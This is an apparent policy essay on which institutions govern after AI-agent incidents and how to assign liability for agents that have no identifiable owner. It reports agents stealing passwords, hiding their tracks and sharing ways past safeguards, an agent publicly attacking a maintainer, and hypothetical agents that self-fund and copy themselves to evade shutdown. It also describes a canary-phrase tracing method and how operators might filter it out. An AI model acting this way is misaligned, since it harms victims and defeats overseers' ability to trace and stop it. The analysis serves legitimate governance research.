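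Whether the public sees an event as a malfunction or an attack can determine which institution takes charge. In *Governing after crisis*, Boin, McConnell and 't Hart (2008) separate crises that begin with natural forces or malfunctions from those that begin with the deliberate acts of "enemies". Engineers and regulators are the obvious people to deal with a malfunction, while securitization becomes much easier if the public accepts that there was an enemy. Most accidents leave little room for argument, since an untrimmed tree, for example, is clearly not an enemy. An AI agent that steals passwords and hides its tracks could plausibly be seen as either malfunctioning or hostile.

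A crisis can also disrupt the dominant way of talking about a subject and so undermine the institutions whose authority rests on it (Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, 2008, *Conclusions*). Before 2019, for example, regulators around the world treated the FAA's approval of an aircraft as good enough. A crisis could similarly end the current reliance on AI developers to judge the safety of their own tests, but it would not determine who replaces them.

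### When security agencies gained from an accident

Security agencies sometimes benefit from accidents, though the five cases might suggest otherwise. On July 17, 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) suspected a bomb or a missile and ran a criminal inquiry alongside the NTSB's investigation for 16 months before concluding that there was no evidence of a crime. In 2000 the NTSB attributed the explosion to fuel vapour in a tank, which a short circuit had probably ignited.

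By then, fear of an enemy had changed policy. A commission that President Bill Clinton appointed weeks after the crash recommended tighter airport security, and the government bought bomb detectors and introduced computerised passenger screening. The inquiry also led Congress in 2000 to require the FBI to take the lead from the NTSB if the attorney general finds that an accident may have been an intentional crime, although this crash turned out not to be one.

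After a Soviet nuclear reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the ministry that built nuclear weapons took charge of enclosing its ruins. The army sent hundreds of thousands of soldiers and reservists to help clean up, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, kept much of the information secret. In 1989 the government merged the civilian ministry that ran the country's reactors with the weapons ministry. The army and the weapons ministry had the people and equipment to deal with a radioactive ruin, and they already dominated Soviet nuclear technology. The absence of a culprit cannot explain their gain in authority, since a court sent the plant's director and two of his colleagues to labour camps in 1987.

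After local and federal officials responded badly to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, President George W. Bush asked whether the armed forces should lead the response to major disasters. In 2006 Congress gave him wider authority to use troops at home after natural disasters, epidemics and other emergencies. State governors objected to losing authority, and Congress repealed the change little more than a year later.

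Accidents can also move power away from the armed forces. Civilian and military authorities in the United States used to manage airspace separately. After several collisions between airliners and other aircraft, including one with an Air Force jet near Las Vegas in 1958, Congress gave control of that airspace to a new civilian agency, the predecessor of today's FAA.

Security agencies took over when officials suspected an enemy or when only the armed forces could cope with the damage, so a security takeover, like a regulator's gain in authority, does not depend on a missing culprit. Suspicion of an enemy matters more for AI, because software can usually be contained without soldiers. TWA 800 shows that a wrong suspicion can still lead to lasting new powers, especially if investigators need more than a year to disprove it.

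### How AI agents differ from these accidents

The July attack came about in a similar way to the Tempe crash. Uber and OpenAI were both testing an experimental system where it could harm strangers, and both had left out an available safeguard. Both later said that a newer version would have helped. Uber told investigators that its improved software would have recognised Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

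But in July there was no obvious operator to blame. The employees nearest to the agents were the on-call staff who let the June run continue, and their names are not public. Public anger may therefore be more likely to reach the company than it was in Tempe. This advantage could disappear if developers put an employee in charge of approving agents' actions, because that person would be as exposed to blame as Vasquez was.

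Perrow's theory also needs adjusting for AI agents. Engineers usually protect complex systems with several safeguards, assuming they rarely fail together. If two independent safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts, both will fail about once in 10,000. But an agent that gets past one safeguard may start working on the next, which a broken alarm would not do. The calculation no longer holds if hundreds of agents probe both safeguards and share what they find, as OpenAI's agents did.

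The July attack killed nobody, so it lacks one of the strongest motives for reform after the ferry disaster and the 737 MAX crashes. The flash crash is a more hopeful comparison for those who want regulators to act. It also killed nobody and arose from programs reacting to one another, but the SEC could respond in weeks because it already had authority over the exchanges. No American regulator has similar authority over the tests AI developers run before release, so Congress would have to create it, as it did for the power grid. If that took as long as it did after the blackout, the first enforceable rules would take effect around May 2030, and by then developers would be testing very different systems.

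Investigators of the ferry, car and airliner accidents knew from the start who owned the machine, but after the flash crash, regulators needed five years to connect Sarao with the orders he had placed that day. The SEC responded to the crash by requiring a record that links every order to the customer behind it. No comparable record exists for the actions of AI agents on the internet.

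## Agents with no identifiable owner

Without a record linking agents' actions to the people behind them, some victims may never learn whom to sue. A court cannot judge whether an unknown company was careless, and investigators cannot read its logs. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) points out that California could sue over the July attack because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez, who founded the advocacy group AI Rights Institute, asks what anyone could do about an agent that no longer has an owner.

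A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on October 1 would make companies liable when their agents hack into other people's systems. It would not help a victim who cannot find the company, or who finds a defendant with no money.

### How an owner goes missing

Sometimes an agent has an owner, but the victim cannot yet identify them. Hugging Face was in this position for several days in July. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the victim sees what the agent did, while the company hosting the agent's AI model has logs linking each request to a customer's account. Neither can easily match its evidence to the other's.

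The owner may also choose to stay hidden. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the programming library Matplotlib, rejected code that an agent had submitted. The agent then researched him and published a post attacking him. According to Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, the person responsible later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said the agent had acted with little oversight.

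Cases involving several companies' models could be harder. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder who lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and recruits small, free ones. Three months later, the FBI arrives because one of these AIs used a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

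Some developers publish their models' weights, which creates a different problem. Anyone can download, change and run these models without an account, so there may be no trail leading to the user, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) warns. Identifying the model would not identify the user, because agents built from the same release share the same digital fingerprint (*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives an example).

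A victim could sue the developer that published the model. But California's AB 316 would not stop the developer from arguing that a stranger altered the model and deployed it. If a court accepted that argument, the victim would have nobody else to sue.

Agents with no identifiable owner are already technically possible, since capable open models exist. It is less clear how often they cause serious harm. Chocron and colleagues cite two major hacking campaigns that relied on models hosted by the models' developers. In one, a suspected Chinese state group used Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 targets. In the other, a lone operator broke into several Mexican government bodies. But developers can detect misuse of models they host, so the known cases probably underrepresent attacks that use open models.

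### Agents that outlast their operators

An agent could also keep running after its operator has died or lost interest. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out what this would require. First, the agent's expected revenue, E[R], must at least equal its operating cost, C, which includes running the model, renting computers, paying for tools and transactions, and repeating failed attempts.

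Even a profitable agent would stop if the company hosting it switched it off. To keep running, it would have to copy itself to other computers faster than people could shut the copies down. It would also have to adapt as websites changed their rules and old ways of earning money stopped working.

Some of what an agent needs to support itself already exists. An agent can hold cryptocurrency without proving its identity, and some providers of AI models and cloud computing accept such payments. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. But most tests of agents' earning power use isolated tasks, so they are weak evidence of whether an agent could support itself for months. Agents also face identity checks, bans on automated accounts and people who trick them out of their money.

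Lopez accepts that nobody has documented an agent of this kind. The policy analyst Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* that the July agents did not qualify, because their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers and someone could always have shut them down. They also did not try to copy their weights or find other computers to run on. Ball still considers ownerless agents inevitable, and says he has met people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release them.

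Ball's prediction rests on his judgement of what AI systems can do or will soon be able to do, not on any observed case. However, developers want commercial agents to earn money, work for long periods and recover from failures. A careless or deliberate release would be enough to make an agent with all three abilities ownerless.

An operator who cannot pay is a much more ordinary problem. A teenager who launches an agent from a laptop could cause losses far beyond the family's savings. Even if everyone agreed that the teenager was at fault, the victim would still go uncompensated.

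### Identifiers and registration

Hadfield (2024), in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, asked whom a customer would sue if an AI agent sold faulty goods or disappeared with a deposit. One answer is to give agents identifiers, like number plates on cars. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes attaching them to individual instances, such as a single chat session, because many people use the same model at once. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an identifier could also connect an agent to the helpers it creates, so that responders could act against only the agents causing harm.

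*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach for a system of registering agents that resembles company law. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Fuller registration would record its purpose, the person or company responsible for deploying it, what data it could use, and how independently it could act. Deployers who registered fully would receive some legal protection.

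Criminals and careless people have little reason to register, and an agent could steal another's identifier. Registration would therefore work best if banks, cloud companies and websites refused to deal with unregistered agents. These businesses and whoever kept the register would then have much of the power to decide which agents could operate. Websites that also serve people would struggle to enforce such a rule, because an agent could pretend to be a person.

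Some of this infrastructure is being built. On November 10, the Linux Foundation, which supports open software projects, launched the Agent Name Service, a system meant to help people verify who is behind an agent. A year earlier, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) had concluded that it was too early to know whether identity systems for agents would work at scale.

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace agents that have no identifier:

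1. An authorised body, such as the police or a website's abuse team, plants an unusual phrase or code in something the agent will read.
2. It tells the companies that host AI models what it planted and roughly when the agent read it.
3. Each company searches its logs for that short period. If the phrase appears, the company can identify the account.

An operator who expected this could filter out odd phrases. The body could then hide the signal in content the agent must understand to do its task, such as an unusual combination of subject and layout on a web page. In tests, simple phrases worked almost perfectly when the operator was not trying to evade detection, and the subtler signals withstood attempts to remove them.

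The method gives investigators no access to a model running on the operator's own computers. It also relies on the host being honest. In July the host and the operator were the same company, so Hugging Face would have depended on OpenAI to search records of its own tests and report the result.

### Insurance and compensation funds

Identifiers help a victim find the operator but do not make the operator able to pay. Legislators could require insurance, as they do for drivers, and create a fund for losses that no policy covers. The American scheme for nuclear accidents, which dates from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, combines private insurance with contributions from the whole industry. Suppose an accident at a large power plant caused $3 billion of damage to the public. Under the limits in force since 2024, the money would come from these layers:

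| Layer | Who pays | Limit | Share of the $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the plant | Private insurers, in return for the operator's premiums | $500 million per site | $500 million |
| Industry pool | Operators of all large reactors, even those with no part in the accident | About $158 million per reactor | $2.5 billion, or about $26 million for each of roughly 95 reactors |
| Anything above the pool | Congress decides whether and how to raise more | No fixed amount | Nothing |

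An operator must carry this cover to keep its licence. After a severe accident, it gives up most of its legal defences, so victims do not have to prove that it was careless. In return, the Act caps what the industry must pay, which critics regard as a subsidy. The pool has never paid a claim, so nobody knows how well it would work after a disaster.

A pool of AI developers, similar to those that cover nuclear reactor accidents, could compensate victims when the responsible company went bankrupt. It would be harder to use for an agent nobody can trace. The operator of a damaged reactor is always known, but members of an AI pool could argue that they were not responsible for a model that a stranger had altered.

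Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau is a useful model for harm caused by AI agents with no identifiable owner. It compensates people injured by uninsured or hit-and-run drivers, and insured motorists fund it through their premiums. An equivalent fund for AI could charge developers and cloud companies, including careful ones.

Claimants would still have to show that an AI agent had harmed them, and a fund that paid only for AI attacks would have to distinguish them from ordinary hacking. The fund's managers would decide whom to compensate, while insurers could require safety measures as a condition of cover. Neither the managers nor the insurers could find the agent or stop it from harming someone else.

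### Making the agent a defendant

A legal person, such as a company, can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. In a resolution of February 16, 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots a similar status in the long run, as "electronic persons" responsible for repairing damage they caused. In the same passage, Parliament suggested compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and registration numbers. In 2020 it rejected legal personality for AI systems.

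*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) revives the idea for agents without an identifiable owner, comparing them with ships, whose owners may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Under maritime law, a claimant can sue the ship itself. If the owner does not appear in court or pay, the court can have the ship seized and sold. This does not require anyone to believe that the ship is conscious or deserves blame.

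Leibo and colleagues considered a simpler rule requiring every agent to have a human or corporate owner or guardian. They rejected it as insufficient because the owner could die or disappear, again leaving the victim with no owner to pursue. Under their approach, a court could seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software. They also suggested that the law could require agents to hold capital or insurance so that successful claimants could collect.

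The comparison with ships fails because a ship cannot copy itself. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could escape a penalty by cloning itself and acquiring new credentials. Seizing one copy of an openly released model would also raise no money, since anyone can download another for free. The agents most likely to pay a judgment would be those with money in a registered account, and those are probably not the ones victims most need to reach.

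Salib and Goldstein (2026) want AI systems to have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries, mainly because they expect this to prevent conflict. They argue that without such rights, humans and AI systems would each have reason to disempower or destroy the other first. An AI that could own property and trade would have something to lose by attacking people. This argument depends on the AI caring about its property. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson treats that as a question to explore, not as a reason to recommend the policy.

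Salib, Goldstein and Yonathan Arbel propose "A-corps", companies that AI agents would run but identifiable humans would own. Each company would have a digital certificate, which an agent would need to spend the company's money or sign contracts for it. A victim could sue the company, and its human owners if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Salib, Goldstein and Arbel admit that voluntary registration would not be enough and want the law to require it, using access to American markets and computing power as leverage.

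The law may already allow something similar. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes the legal scholar Shawn Bayern's argument that anyone can give software legal personality by putting it in control of a limited liability company. In July 2026, an AI company's chief executive and Delaware's secretary of state invited companies to help design a legal framework for AI agents in Delaware (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026).

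*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan 2026) proposes treating abandoned agents as property. Fagan argues that an untraceable agent on a private server should usually belong to whoever controls the server, and that one running in the cloud should belong to the first person to gain access and take custody of it. If an agent is not worth capturing, governments or charities could offer a bounty, which would have to be large if the new owner also became liable for what the agent did next.

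### How personhood could restore the developer's shield

Critics fear that people would use legally liable machines to protect themselves. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) summarises this worry by calling such machines "human liability shields". For example, a developer could set up an agent as a legal person, give it $10,000 and collect its profits every week. If the agent caused $5 million of damage, the victim could win in court but recover almost nothing. The developer would not need to argue that the AI acted by itself, because the law would already treat the AI as a separate defendant.

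A rule that applied only to agents without a known owner would also encourage owners to make themselves impossible to find so that they could avoid liability. Compulsory capital or insurance would reduce this incentive if agents could not operate without it.

However, treating an agent as a defendant need not limit anyone else's liability. Someone injured by a delivery driver can often sue both the driver and the employer. A legislature could likewise let victims sue an agent, its developer and its operator, and courts could disregard sham companies, as they sometimes do now. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) accepts that legislators could create corporate structures for AI, but argues that any limit on liability should be transparent and subject to the rules that bind other companies.

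The political risk is that businesses would ask for the limit too. The Slovak blogger Lopušek reports in *Sme pripravení na nové virtuálne entity v našich životoch?* that in May 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed companies run by AI agents and described limited liability as a condition of their existence. The historian Yuval Noah Harari responded by asking who would go to prison. Lopušek adds that the bill still requires a human administrator and preserves directors' liability, so someone would still answer for the company.

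Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose AI personhood altogether in *The Rights Monster* and recommend registration and control by natural persons. Ohio's House Bill 469 would deny AI systems "any form of legal personhood" (quoted in Institute for Family Studies, 2026). In a June 2026 poll cited by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI personhood, 77 per cent of registered voters wanted AI always to be a tool under human control, and 11 per cent favoured eventual rights or personhood. The pollsters asked about AI's status and rights, so the result does not show whether voters would object to suing an ownerless agent for its money.

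Lopez thinks that neither destroying ownerless agents nor waiting for proof that they are conscious would work, and calls for an AI credit system. The AI Rights Institute's *What We Believe and What We Don't Believe* describes the group's broader approach, based on reputation and legal liability. Agents would need a good record to do business, and people who supplied computing power to malicious agents could be liable for the damage. The institute has an interest in this solution because it is building a reputation tracker. Supplier liability is the more promising part of the plan, because an agent could abandon a bad reputation by starting again under a new name, while a cloud company could not disappear so easily.

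### Whether ownerless agents favour security agencies

The case for involving security agencies is stronger with an ownerless agent than it was with the July attack, because no company could switch the agent off. Officials would have to find its copies and shut them down. They might also suspect a foreign government, since they could not tell from an altered open model who had sent it.

Police can sometimes remove harmful software under ordinary law without first arresting the people behind it. In December 2023, with a judge's permission, the FBI remotely removed malware that Chinese state hackers had installed on hundreds of American routers. A similar warrant could cover an agent's copies on American computers, and a court would decide how far officials could go.

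An agent spread across several countries would be harder to stop. If a foreign hosting company refused to help, American officials might turn to the intelligence agencies or the military's Cyber Command, which can operate against computers abroad. Civilian regulators would still have some leverage over an agent that pays to rent computers, because they could require cloud companies and cryptocurrency exchanges to verify their customers, much as banks do. These checks would not stop an agent running on hacked computers, and security agencies would have the strongest claim to take over in that case.
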